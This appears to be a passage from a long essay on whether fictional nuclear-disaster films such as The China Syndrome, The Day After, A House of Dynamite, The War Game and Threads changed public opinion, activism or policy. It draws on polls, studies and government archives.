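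The strongest organizations to come out of the accident were near the plant. Two citizen groups, Three Mile Island Alert and the Susquehanna Valley Alliance, tried to stop the utility from restarting the undamaged reactor in 1985 and were still monitoring the cleanup ten years after the accident. They had a company to oppose and new misconduct to object to. The Los Angeles Times' *Three Mile Island* mentions a guilty plea in 1984 over false leak-test results at the damaged reactor, which were similar to the forged X-rays in *The China Syndrome*. The film could suggest that utilities falsify records, but local activists needed a real utility that had done so.

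### Reactor orders and new rules

The decline of nuclear plant construction in the United States began before 1979, the year many people remember as its end. American utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973, but only 11 from 1975 through 1978. The oil crisis had raised fuel prices and inflation, which made it expensive to borrow money for a plant, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had predicted. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 and canceled nine of the 191 nuclear projects then planned or under way. In March 1978, a year before the film, *Business Week* warned that the industry might collapse.

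The film and the accident therefore can't have caused the slump, though the accident probably made it harder to reverse. A year later, Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* quoted an industry official as saying, "we're fighting for our lives." We can only guess how many orders utilities would have placed in a calmer decade.

The changes in regulation are much easier to trace. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months. Its staff took more than 150 depositions and collected about 300 cubic feet of documents. In October 1979 the commission reported that the "basic problems are people-related". Operators' training was shallow, and the control room overwhelmed them with alarms without clearly showing whether a crucial valve was open. The investigators also learned of a similar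 chain of events at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. An operator there had closed a second valve in time, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had effectively warned other plants.

Carter's staff and the agencies concerned endorsed 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations. The NRC stopped issuing licenses while it worked out reforms, and its own task force called for better operator training and for instruments that directly showed the water level in the core. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards at its plants. But the commission narrowly rejected a moratorium on new construction permits, and Carter refused to abandon nuclear power.

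The film had little to do with the content of these reforms. Its villains are a contractor who fakes safety records and executives who don't want to pay for repairs. Reforms based on the plot would have started with weld inspections. Kemeny's commission did find lapses in quality control, but it focused mostly on training, control room design and the sharing of information between plants. It learned about problems in those areas from witnesses and internal documents.

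Birkland compared the politics of nuclear accidents with those of oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes. He concluded that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill because the harm in Pennsylvania was intangible, unlike visible oil on a beach, and because the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarized.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave both supporters and opponents of nuclear power evidence for their views. Nobody died, but when workers opened the reactor about five years later, they discovered that half the fuel had melted, as Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them* explains. Supporters could say that the safety systems had worked, while opponents could say that Pennsylvania had been lucky. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,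 gives a more favorable account, presenting the accident as a case in which the public successfully demanded legislation. Regulators did change a great deal, but the accident didn't settle the argument over whether to build reactors at all.

### Fiction as a frame

If the film *The China Syndrome* mattered politically, it probably did so by shaping how people understood the accident. The fullest case for this is Weimberg's essay *The China Syndrome* (1981), published in the film journal *Jump Cut*. He compares four scenarios. With the film alone, audiences would have seen an unusual thriller, and the industry would have dismissed it as fiction. With the accident alone, most Americans would have seen it as another distant news story. Had the accident come first, the film would have looked like an attempt to cash in. He argues that only the actual order could move people to act, because the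 film had made them feel what a nuclear emergency was like and the accident then proved that feeling justified. The accident also discredited the experts who had just called the plot impossible. Weimberg adds that people did not need to have seen the film, as long as they knew it had come first.

The argument about experts is persuasive, since utilities had put their reassurances in writing only days earlier. In later polls, majorities consistently accused the company that ran Three Mile Island of concealing the danger, as the utility does in the film. But the company's early statements had been misleading enough to create that suspicion without the film.

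Weimberg's claim that the accident would have had little political effect by itself is weaker. He points out that gasoline shortages and a New York blackout had provoked no comparable protest. But no organized national movement was waiting to use those events, and neither made 144,000 people leave home for fear of radiation. The fire at Browns Ferry is a closer comparison, because it was a serious reactor accident without a film. It produced no demonstrations on the scale of 1979, but the emergency lasted hours rather than days.

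The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island, and no hit film had prepared Americans for it. Rosa found that Chernobyl had little effect on American support for new plants, as Weimberg would have predicted. But the reactor was of a foreign design on another continent, and many Americans had already turned against nuclear power. Gallup gives Chernobyl more weight, linking the sharp rise in opposition to local plants between 1976 and 1986 to both accidents.

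Unlike *The China Syndrome*, which was released before the accident at Three Mile Island, HBO's miniseries *Chernobyl* (2019) came out 33 years after the disaster it dramatized. It therefore can't be used to test whether a story prepares people to react to an accident, but it is relevant to whether drama can renew interest in a danger that nobody disputes is real.

For *The China Syndrome*, the frame explanation best fits the news coverage, and there is little evidence that the film changed opinion or brought people to rallies. Its effect on one viewer is well documented. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* that seeing the film gave Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, the idea for *The Day After*.

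## The Day After and the nuclear freeze movement

Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who got the idea for *The Day After* from *The China Syndrome*, wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to people in an ordinary American town. ABC broadcast the film on Sunday, 20 November 1983, and about 100 million people watched. By then, hundreds of thousands of Americans had marched for a nuclear freeze, a mutual halt by the United States and the Soviet Union to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Organizers expected the film to bring them many more supporters. Because ABC announced the date in advance, researchers could question people before and after the broadcast, which nobody had done for *The China Syndrome*, and they have studied the film more thoroughly than any other fictional catastrophe.

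### A film about ordinary Americans

The story takes place in Kansas City, Missouri, in the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, and on the surrounding farms, where the Air Force kept missiles in underground silos. A doctor named Russell Oakes goes about his work and a farming family, the Dahlbergs, prepares for a wedding while a crisis worsens in Germany. Then nuclear war begins and Kansas City burns. The rest of the film follows the survivors, most of whom are dying of radiation sickness. Farmers scoff at government advice to scrape the poisoned topsoil off their fields and replant. Squatters kill Jim Dahlberg on his own land. In the last scene, Oakes weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger comforts him.

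ABC insisted that the film was apolitical. As Overpeck recounts, the Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, so the filmmakers did without the government's help. They also cut a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to station in West Germany, and no character expresses a political opinion. But the writer, Edward Hume, had relied on books by disarmament campaigners and on government studies of the destruction a nuclear war would cause. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told reporters that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". He was alluding to officials who had described nuclear war as survivable, including Thomas K. Jones of the Defense Department, who had said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

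Meyer preferred television to cinemas because he wanted to reach people who were not already convinced, such as "the guy who's waiting for The Flying Nun", an old comedy series. Advertisers were reluctant to buy time during a film about nuclear war. ABC had planned four hours over two nights, but Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* explains that the network could sell only a little over ten minutes of commercials and cut the film to a two-hour slot. According to Overpeck, ABC reportedly sold the commercials for less than its original asking price of $135,000 per 30 seconds.

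The broadcast had a rating of 46 and a share of 62, meaning that 46 percent of American homes with a television were watching, and 62 percent of those with a set on. No television film had drawn a larger audience, though the final episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* had drawn nearly 106 million people earlier that year.

### The freeze before the film

The freeze movement was already large before *The Day After* aired. Catholic bishops, Presbyterians and Baptists had endorsed a freeze in 1981. In June 1982, hundreds of thousands of people marched for nuclear disarmament in New York. Polls that year found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor one. In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected a freeze that October, three weeks before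 the broadcast.

Fear of war had also been high for some time. In late 1981, three-quarters of Americans told pollsters they expected a nuclear war. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, examined polls from throughout the 1980s and found that such expectations peaked in 1982. They were falling by the autumn of 1983, even though the astronomer Carl Sagan had just launched a campaign to publicize "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from burning cities would darken and freeze the planet.

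Given these dates, *The Day After* cannot have started the freeze movement by alarming a complacent public. The dates also make a small change in opinion hard to interpret. If nearly everyone who could be persuaded to support a freeze already did, even a very persuasive film would not have raised support much.

### The campaign around the broadcast

Freeze organizers obtained copies of the film well ahead of the broadcast and began preparing in late summer. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one of them told the *New York Times*. Three national groups worked together: the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), a doctors' organization that lectured on the medical effects of nuclear war.

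Antinuclear groups sent local activists kits for holding viewing parties, where neighbors could discuss the film after watching it. The discussion questions came from a guide that ABC's community relations department had helped write. The Freeze Campaign and SANE wanted advertisements to carry local telephone numbers as well as a national one, so that worried viewers would reach an organizer in their own town. They coached volunteers for interviews, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs and 100 radio programs around the day of the broadcast. One new group licensed the toll-free number 800-NUCLEAR from an entrepreneur and planned to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to carry the advertisement that night or for 48 hours afterwards.

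Organizers were careful to look like ordinary citizens. The deputy director of Ground Zero, another antinuclear group, suggested using the American flag at events so that people would stop thinking of peace work as unpatriotic. In Lawrence, more than 500 people held a candlelight vigil, and the mayor offered the town as the site of a summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

Supporters of nuclear deterrence complained that they had not received advance copies. The evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded equal time on ABC. William F. Buckley, founder of the conservative magazine *National Review*, called the activists' kits "nuclear war prevention kits" and said he would report the senders for fraud if they failed to include an MX missile. The magazine's publisher predicted public hysteria. David Gergen, the White House communications director, made the more substantial objection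 that the film showed how horrible nuclear war would be but not how to prevent it.

*The Apocalypse will be Televised* (Underwood, 2011) describes staff memoranda in the Reagan Library that set out a three-part White House plan for responding to *The Day After*. Officials would repeat that deterrence was the best way to prevent a nuclear war, senior figures such as Secretary of State George Shultz would go on television to reassure people, and if necessary the administration would use anticommunist attacks. Administrations seldom take such trouble over a television film, so the memoranda are good evidence that the film got the government's attention before it aired.

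Psychologists and teachers also issued warnings. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, issued its first advisory to parents, asking them not to let children watch the film alone. Some psychiatrists thought adults shouldn't watch it alone either. All this was good publicity, and tens of millions more people watched than anyone had expected.

### Shultz's reply

ABC followed the film with a live discussion program, *Viewpoint*. The host, Ted Koppel, began by assuring viewers that Lawrence, Kansas City, Chicago and Moscow were still there. He then interviewed Shultz, who called the film a vivid portrayal of the fact that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and said that preventing one had been American policy for decades. Shultz said that the country kept nuclear weapons to make sure nobody used them, and that the administration wanted both sides to have fewer.

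Because no one in the film mentioned a freeze, Shultz could easily accept everything in it and present it as an argument for what the administration was already doing. Supporters of a freeze had a proposal ready, as Kingdon recommends in his account of policy windows, but Shultz, their opponent, was the first to tell the audience what the film implied.

A panel discussion followed, with Sagan, Buckley, the writer Elie Wiesel and three former senior officials, Robert McNamara, Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft. Kissinger called the film "simple-minded" and complained about making policy by "scaring ourselves to death". The studio audience didn't seem frightened. Several people had taken notes during the film and asked well-informed questions. One cited a scholarly argument against a unilateral freeze.

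### Opinions about policy

Several teams of researchers had prepared for the broadcast. For *Before and After The Day After*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys that evening, before and after the film. They found that the film had not transformed people's views on armaments or nuclear war. The one surprising change helped President Reagan, and the researchers called it a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the extra support that presidents often get when the country seems to be in danger. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, probably from the same study, in which support for the freeze did not change either.

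The two surveys were only a few hours apart, so other news had little chance to influence the answers. But a survey on the same night can't detect opinions that change slowly, as people talk to friends or read about the subject.

Later surveys found no change in policy views either. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research on the film and listed 14 papers on this point. The studies covered national samples, local samples and classes of students, questioned from minutes to months after the broadcast. None found an effect on the nuclear policies that people preferred. Fiske noted that 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase. That can't fully explain the results, though, because opinions on defense spending and trust in the government's handling of war and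 peace did not change either.

Fiske describes an earlier study that offers evidence that the limited effect of *The Day After* wasn't due to its being fiction. In 1970, researchers tested reactions to *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary made from footage of the two bombed cities and their victims, and found the same limited effect. People who saw it were more anxious and had less desire to survive a nuclear war, but they didn't change their views on nuclear policy.

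Viewers also tended to find support in *The Day After* for what they already believed. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* talked to two politically active families: the Bartons, who supported a freeze, and the Levys, who supported deterrence. Both families thought the film argued against deterrence. The Bartons welcomed it as a slap in the face to complacent people, while the Levys dismissed it as propaganda. Neither family could point to a scene that had influenced them.

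### Thoughts, feelings and intentions

The psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) thought that the pollsters had asked about too little. In *Fallout From The Day After*, they surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards, asking about much more than government policy. After the broadcast, people thought more about nuclear war, saw less chance of surviving one, had less wish to survive it, and reacted more passively to the idea. They also reported less efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists and that one can carry it out. Here it meant confidence that their own political action could help prevent a war. Yet more of them than before intended to take part in antinuclear activities.

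Many of these changes occurred in the whole sample, including people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity must have contributed. A panel study by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman supports this conclusion. As Fiske reports, they found that people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others. Coverage and conversation seem to have had more effect than the film itself, and people's political attitudes changed less than how much they thought about nuclear war. Feldman and Sigelman did find that viewers expected less food and medical care and fewer survivors in the aftermath. Thought and worry increased most among less-educated viewers.

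People who had not watched the film also changed, which makes its effect harder to calculate. They were the natural control group, but they too had lived through weeks of magazine covers, school warnings and arguments at work about the film. Subtracting their change from the viewers' change therefore removes part of the film's influence. But counting the viewers' whole change would attribute the effects of unrelated news to the film. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe, which might have made anyone more pessimistic. The film's effect must lie between the two results. The most direct evidence for it is that the intention to act rose most among people who had seen the film.

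Even salience depended on how researchers asked about it. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as their primary concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers gave it no more importance than non-viewers did. The film seems to have brought the subject to mind more readily without moving it ahead of people's everyday worries. Viewers also talked about nuclear issues more, but Miller and Quarles attributed that to the kind of people who chose to watch.

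Other researchers also had trouble comparing people who watched the film with people who didn't. A University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, reported no effects of seeing the film, but found that people who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch it. Such people are also more likely to become activists, so a simple comparison of viewers with nonviewers would make the film look more mobilizing than it was.

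In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) and his colleagues predicted that the film would make viewers less willing to work against nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. They tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. Nonviewers, oddly, had become more favorable toward nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the publicity had made both groups think about the subject, and that those who hadn't seen the film had milder thoughts. There may well be other explanations, since the group of viewers was small and students chose for themselves whether to watch. The results bear more on attitudes than on the prediction about willingness to act.

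These studies disagree mostly because they measured different outcomes. A person may think about nuclear war every day for two weeks, feel worse about it and even plan to attend a meeting, without changing an opinion about the freeze. The surveys that found "no effect" mainly measured such opinions, while Schofield and Pavelchak looked at thoughts, feelings and intentions. The one real contradiction is that Fiske's review found no effect on people's sense of political efficacy or on how likely they thought a war was, while Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both. Fiske summarized many samples and they reported on one, so the drop in efficacy is uncertain. But there is no sign that the film made people feel more capable, which is what an organizer would have wanted most.

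According to Fiske, people's heightened awareness of nuclear war faded after several weeks. Their stronger emotions lasted at least a couple of weeks.

### Calls, letters and hotlines

Fiske, drawing on Schofield and Pavelchak's work, writes that *The Day After* brought no flood of calls or mail to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. The morning papers had made the public response sound large. Thousands of people did telephone someone after the film, and the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls. But ABC reported about 1,000 calls, most of them favorable, or one for every 100,000 people in an audience of 100 million.

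The expected panic did not occur either. PSR members had cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, and counselors staffed special hotlines, which received few calls. An operator in the Washington area said people seemed to have had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one". Some children asked when the scary part would start, though others were upset.

Viewers contacted antinuclear groups, some by calling a toll-free number that had appeared on television and others by getting in touch with PSR. Most wanted information and did not offer to volunteer. This was still a bigger response than most political broadcasts get, and it fits the survey evidence of a rise in intentions. Crossen and colleagues checked with antinuclear groups, Congress, ABC, the White House and counseling services, and concluded that the film had not mobilized a new crusade.

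That check mattered because a national poll could easily have missed a wave of recruits. If one viewer in 10,000 had joined a freeze group, the movement would have gained 10,000 members, but a survey of a thousand people would probably not have included any of them. For a campaign, 10,000 committed people may be worth more than a small shift in the opinions of millions. The groups' monthly membership and donation records would be the best evidence on recruitment, but the available evidence is mostly the impressions of people who hoped the film had worked. One activist with a nurses' group predicted that the broadcast would be "the B.C. and A.D. of the movement". A PSR position paper claimed that more people now wanted to join the search for solutions, but cited no research.

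Six months later, the *New York Times* reported on a discussion among high school students from the New York and Chicago areas. One senior, about to vote for the first time, said nuclear weapons would be a major factor in the decision, partly because of the film. Another student said he and his friends had talked about it for a few days and then got tired of it.

### The freeze after the film

The freeze campaign weakened in 1984, although organizers had hoped *The Day After* would strengthen it. That November, Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. According to *Scared stiff* (1986), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article advising peace activists, millions of people had joined the campaign in 1982 because it gave them "credible hope". Three years later, many of them had lost faith in it, and some had moved to other approaches while others had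 stopped taking part. The Freeze Campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

The film didn't cause this decline. The Senate had already rejected the freeze, the Soviet walkout had left no negotiations in which to pursue it, and fear of war had been easing for a year. Perhaps the movement would have faded faster without the broadcast. But the campaign was losing reasons to think the freeze could still happen, and the film could not supply any. Many activists already knew how terrible a nuclear war would be. In the same article, an audience member interrupts a standard speech about the effects of a bomb on the local town to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

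Overpeck concludes that the nuclear debate shaped the film and the response to it, but that the film did not change the terms of the debate. Both sides used it for campaigns they were already running. He still rejects calling it a pseudo-event, Boorstin's term for something staged mainly to get reported, because the broadcast led many people to argue, attend vigils and engage with a serious public question. He describes this as popular action without political change. The surveys support the lack of political change better than the popular action, since groups had organized much of the activity he lists before the film aired.

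David Craig, a television producer who teaches at the University of Southern California, makes a much larger claim for the film. The subtitle of his book credits it with having "Helped End the Cold War". GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) includes an interview with Craig, whose case depends heavily on Reagan, who saw the film before the public did and later signed a treaty on missiles in Europe. The film could have helped end the Cold War through its influence on Reagan, even if the other 100 million viewers changed nothing. There is little evidence that it did so through public pressure. Surveys did not show the film turning Americans against the arms race, and voters reelected Reagan by a landslide a year later.

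### A House of Dynamite

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is the nearest recent equivalent. A single missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago, and American officials have about 18 minutes to decide what to do. The film ends before the audience learns what happens to the city. Netflix released it online on 24 October 2025 after a short run in cinemas.

The film was a hit by streaming standards. Dillon and Lee (2025), in *Top 10 Movies and Shows on Netflix*, report 22.1 million views in its first three days, the most of any English-language film on the service that week. It reached 75.5 million by the end of the year, according to TheWrap's *7 Takeaways From New Netflix Data Dump*. These figures are not comparable with ABC's, because they are worldwide and because Netflix calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the film's length (*What We Watched the Second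 Half of 2025*, 2026). A family watching the whole film together counts as one view, as do two people who each watch half of it separately.

A count of American homes gives a better comparison. The measurement company Samba TV estimates that 1.9 million households in the United States watched Bigelow's film during its first weekend, according to TheWrap's *Netflix's Nuclear Drama Film Blows Past Box Office Hits*. That is between 1 and 2 percent of American households, whereas 46 percent of homes with a television watched *The Day After* on a single evening. More people saw Bigelow's film later, but on different days from their colleagues and neighbors. Like a real disaster, *The Day After* reached much of the country at the same time, which a streaming film rarely does.

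The government again felt it had to respond. In the film, the secretary of defense complains that a $50 billion missile defense system has only a 50 percent chance of stopping an attack. On 16 October, before the Netflix release, the Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo, which Bloomberg obtained. NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix’s ‘A House of Dynamite’ over defense missile portrayal* quotes the memo's claim that the 50 percent figure came from earlier prototypes and that current interceptors had shown "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Planned tests don't establish how well the system would work in a surprise attack, but the memo gave reporters a factual dispute to write about. The Pentagon also used the film much as Shultz had used *The Day After*, saying the story showed that deterrence can fail and that the country therefore needed an active missile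 defense.

Arms control groups promoted the film too, though on a far smaller scale than in 1983. Ploughshares' *Netflix and Not-So-Chill* pointed readers to a messaging guide for advocates, an email course on nuclear films and its own podcast. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay *Why A House of Dynamite is a Wake-Up Call for Gen Z* expresses hope that the film will reach young adults who avoid political news. It mentions a 2019 poll in which nuclear disarmament was not among young adults' twelve main concerns, and it praises the filmmakers for not offering easy answers such as voting or signing a petition. That is a strange thing to praise in a film meant to mobilize people, because those who were already worried in 1983 asked what they could do.

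No one seems to have published a before-and-after survey of the film's viewers, so its effect on opinion or action is unknown. Such a survey would be harder to run than it was in 1983, because researchers would have to follow people for weeks, record when each of them watched, and find enough viewers when most households had not seen the film. Viewers who wanted to act had no mass campaign like the freeze to join and no local organizer to call.

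## The War Game and Threads in Britain

In 1965, eighteen years before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, the BBC made *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's film about a nuclear attack on Kent, and then decided not to show it. It stayed off British television until 1985, after the BBC had broadcast *Threads* (1984), a longer and bleaker film about the destruction of Sheffield. Researchers studied British audiences less closely than American ones, but the government's files on *The War Game* are unusually full and record what officials thought such a film would do to the public.

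### An old agreement

*The War Game* lasts 47 minutes and looks like a newsreel. Firestorms burn through Kentish towns, policemen shoot the dying, and a bucket fills with wedding rings for identifying the dead. Between these scenes, people answer questions about nuclear war and show how little they know. Watkins told Blue and Gill (1965) that his story was conjecture based on "the arithmetic of Britain", and that the information was scattered across probably more than a hundred books. The Home Office, which was responsible for civil defence, had refused to help him for security reasons.

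The government had worried about such programs for at least ten years. Goodwin's *Low Conspiracy?* (2005) describes how the minister responsible for broadcasting asked the BBC in December 1954 to submit any script about nuclear weapons in advance. The BBC's chairman protested in writing in January, but three weeks later he agreed at a private meeting that the BBC would keep in close touch with the government on the subject. The defence minister, Harold Macmillan, had explained that he didn't want people to decide the hydrogen bomb was so terrible that home defence was pointless. That summer the physicist Joseph Rotblat planned to talk about radioactive fallout on the current affairs program *Panorama*. He withdrew when the producers told him not to discuss it, and an astronomer talked about spaceships and satellites instead.

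Sir Norman Brook, the government's most senior civil servant, attended the private meeting. He had spent years planning for the aftermath of a nuclear attack on Britain. By 1965 he was Lord Normanbrook, chairman of the BBC.

### How the BBC decided

Cook (2017), in *Who banned the war game?*, reconstructs the decision from Cabinet Office files. Normanbrook and the BBC's director-general, Sir Hugh Greene, had wanted to drop the film at the script stage, but their program managers persuaded them to let Watkins make it. On 6 September 1965, Normanbrook told his successor as cabinet secretary, Sir Burke Trend, that the government ought to see the film before the BBC decided whether to broadcast it. In a follow-up letter, which Goodwin quotes, he warned of a "significant effect on public attitudes towards the policy of the nuclear deterrent".

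Two days after the first conversation, Normanbrook and Greene had lunch with a minister, Herbert Bowden. Both assumed the answer would be no. In that case, Greene offered to announce that the BBC itself had decided not to show the film.

Officials from several departments watched *The War Game* at the BBC on 24 September. According to the BBC's minutes, they all thought it would increase support for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Trend then drafted a paper on possible objections. He suggested the film was no worse than many violent films on television, so the government could hardly object to it as indecent. It could call the film misleading or say that showing it would be politically inexpedient. The second argument would be embarrassing because it meant admitting that the government did not want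 another public debate about the bomb.

The timing made the film more awkward, because Harold Wilson's Labour government was reviewing civil defence to save money and Trend expected the results to be hard to justify to the public. Cook points out that viewers might have responded to the film by demanding more spending on shelters and rescue services, just as ministers were preparing to cut it.

On 12 October, Wilson decided that his government would offer no opinion on whether to show the film. Civil servants could give Normanbrook their views privately. At a meeting on 5 November, Trend told him that the film ignored what governments would do to prevent a war and showed civil defence in disarray. Trend said that if the BBC did broadcast the film, it might alter it or follow it with a discussion. Normanbrook reported to Greene that "Whitehall will be relieved if the BBC decides not to show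 it".

The BBC announced its decision on 26 November, calling the film "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting" and denying any outside pressure. A few days later, the Home Office drafted a reply, since published by the National Archives, to a member of Parliament who had asked about such pressure. The accompanying notes state that the officials had expressed no view on whether the BBC should show the film. That may have been formally true, but Normanbrook had understood what they wanted.

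### Censorship or the BBC's own choice

No surviving document records who made the final decision, or why. In 1980 Greene's authorized biographer, Michael Tracey, suggested that Normanbrook had played the key role. Greene replied that the decision had been his alone, and he maintained this until he died.

James Chapman (2006) argues in *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)* that the BBC made its own decision to ban the film. He holds Normanbrook responsible, with Greene's support, and attributes the decision to institutional and cultural pressures. He rejects Watkins's belief in a conspiracy to keep the truth about nuclear war from the public. Mike Wayne accused Chapman of making excuses for a broadcaster that was too close to the state. Shaw (2006), in *The BBC, the State and Cold War Culture*, sets the ban within the BBC's relationship with the state, which mattered to both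 because audiences at home and abroad trusted the BBC during the Cold War.

Cook gives the government a larger part than Chapman does, but in The Conversation's *The War Game* he calls the censorship "entirely consensual" at the top of the BBC. His evidence for this is strong, since Greene had offered a cover story before any official had seen the film. It is weaker as proof that the stated reason was false, because the home secretary mentioned the film's "horror scenes" when giving his personal opinion against showing it, and Greene later said the film had horrified him more than it had Normanbrook.

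The historians disagree mainly about whether to call this state censorship. The government gave no order, but the BBC's leaders suppressed The War Game knowing that this would please the government. Either way, officials spent two months considering a 47-minute film because they expected it to change people's minds.

The expectations of Trend and his colleagues aren't evidence of how the film would have affected the public. They had no surveys to consult, and they had reason to be cautious even if they thought the risk was small. Civil servants would lose almost nothing if the BBC withheld a harmless film, but they would have to deal with the consequences if a broadcast revived CND.

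### In cinemas and public halls

The ban applied only to television. *The War Game* opened at the National Film Theatre in London in April 1966, and the British Film Institute distributed it to cinemas and private groups. It won the Academy Award for best documentary feature the following year. In New Zealand, according to Salient's *The War Game* (1968), distributors began with midweek showings in two suburban Auckland cinemas, and the response so far exceeded their expectations that they released the film nationwide.

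CND showed the film at meetings and presented it as the truth that the authorities had tried to hide. Shaw says that by 1985 it was a "highly effective recruiting tool" for peace groups. This is plausible, because people upset by the film could speak to an organizer before leaving. But nobody seems to have surveyed these audiences before and after a screening, or counted how many joined.

CND's membership figures show no surge after the film's release. The organization began keeping a national membership only in the mid-1960s, so there is no comparable number from before the ban. It had about 1,500 members in 1967 and 3,000 in 1968, then stayed between about 2,000 and 3,200 until 1978, although the film was available to any local group throughout those years. Demand for the film revived in the early 1980s, when new missiles were already bringing thousands of people to CND, so the film probably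 gained at least as much from the movement as it contributed.

These figures don't show whether Trend's colleagues were right about a television broadcast, because the ban kept the film from the audience they were worried about. When the BBC showed it on 31 July 1985, during a season marking 40 years since the bombing of Hiroshima, the journalist Ludovic Kennedy estimated that up to 6 million people had already seen it. They had seen it over 19 years, and many had gone to an art cinema or a peace meeting to watch it.

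The ban may still have given *The War Game* more force than a broadcast would have. Newman, in *The War Game Review*, points out that its cinema run kept it available for years, while many less controversial BBC programs were broadcast once and disappeared. The ban also gave campaigners a real institution to accuse, which fictional disasters usually don't provide. But the public wasn't especially outraged. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*, the popular press mostly approved of the BBC's decision and often treated the film as CND propaganda.

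The ban also kept the film off television when it had its best chance to affect policy. In the autumn of 1965, ministers were deciding what to do about civil defence, the subject on which the film was most damaging. They announced their cuts in February 1966, two months before the cinema release, and by 1968 they had abolished the volunteer Civil Defence Corps. A broadcast might have forced them to defend the cuts in public, though Cook suggests the result could have been more money for civil defence rather than the disarmament that CND wanted. The ban probably made the film more famous and more useful to activists, but less of a problem for the government.

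### A city and thirteen years

By 1984 the BBC was willing to broadcast a film at least as disturbing as *The War Game*. Barry Hines wrote *Threads*, and Mick Jackson, who worked in the BBC's science department, directed it. Ruth and Jimmy, a young couple in Sheffield, are expecting a baby and decorating a flat while news of a crisis in Iran plays in the background. Missiles destroy the city, and its chief executive tries to direct the emergency services from a basement and fails. The story continues for 13 years, through radiation sickness, cold and hunger, until Ruth's daughter is living among people who have almost lost the use of language.

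In *Threads*, a narrator from the BBC science series *Horizon* calmly gives facts and casualty figures throughout. According to a BBC press release reproduced in The National Archives' *Nuclear war on TV*, the filmmakers relied on research by scientific and professional bodies in Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The evening after *Threads* aired, BBC2 showed a documentary about nuclear winter. In BFI's *The night the country didn't sleep*, Jackson says that *The War Game* was devastating when it was factual, but that Watkins had added his own antiwar opinions, which helped critics dismiss it as left-wing propaganda. Jackson did not want *Threads* to be "so easily dismissible".

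*Threads* drew 6.9 million viewers when it was broadcast on 23 September 1984, according to *Discover the post-apocalyptic nightmare of this landmark social drama* (Bitel, 2018). That was about one person in eight, a much smaller share of the country than *The Day After* had reached in the United States. But more people saw *Threads* in one evening than Kennedy thought had seen *The War Game* in two decades.

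These viewers had been hearing about nuclear war for years. In 1980 the government had published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that advised families to build an indoor shelter from doors and mattresses. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*. Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free city that year, and many other councils, mostly run by Labour, did the same. In 1982 so many of them refused to take part in Hard Rock, a national civil defence exercise, that the government called it off. Unlike filmmakers, councils could obstruct the government, and ministers responded the next year with regulations that required them to plan for war.

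South Yorkshire was one of the nuclear-free areas, which is partly why the filmmakers chose Sheffield. The county council published its own guide, *South Yorkshire and Nuclear War*, in the month the film was broadcast, according to *Threads*, an article on a Cold War history website. The film contained no advice. According to KQED, viewers learned from it that nothing they did would keep them safe and that the best they could hope for was a quick death.

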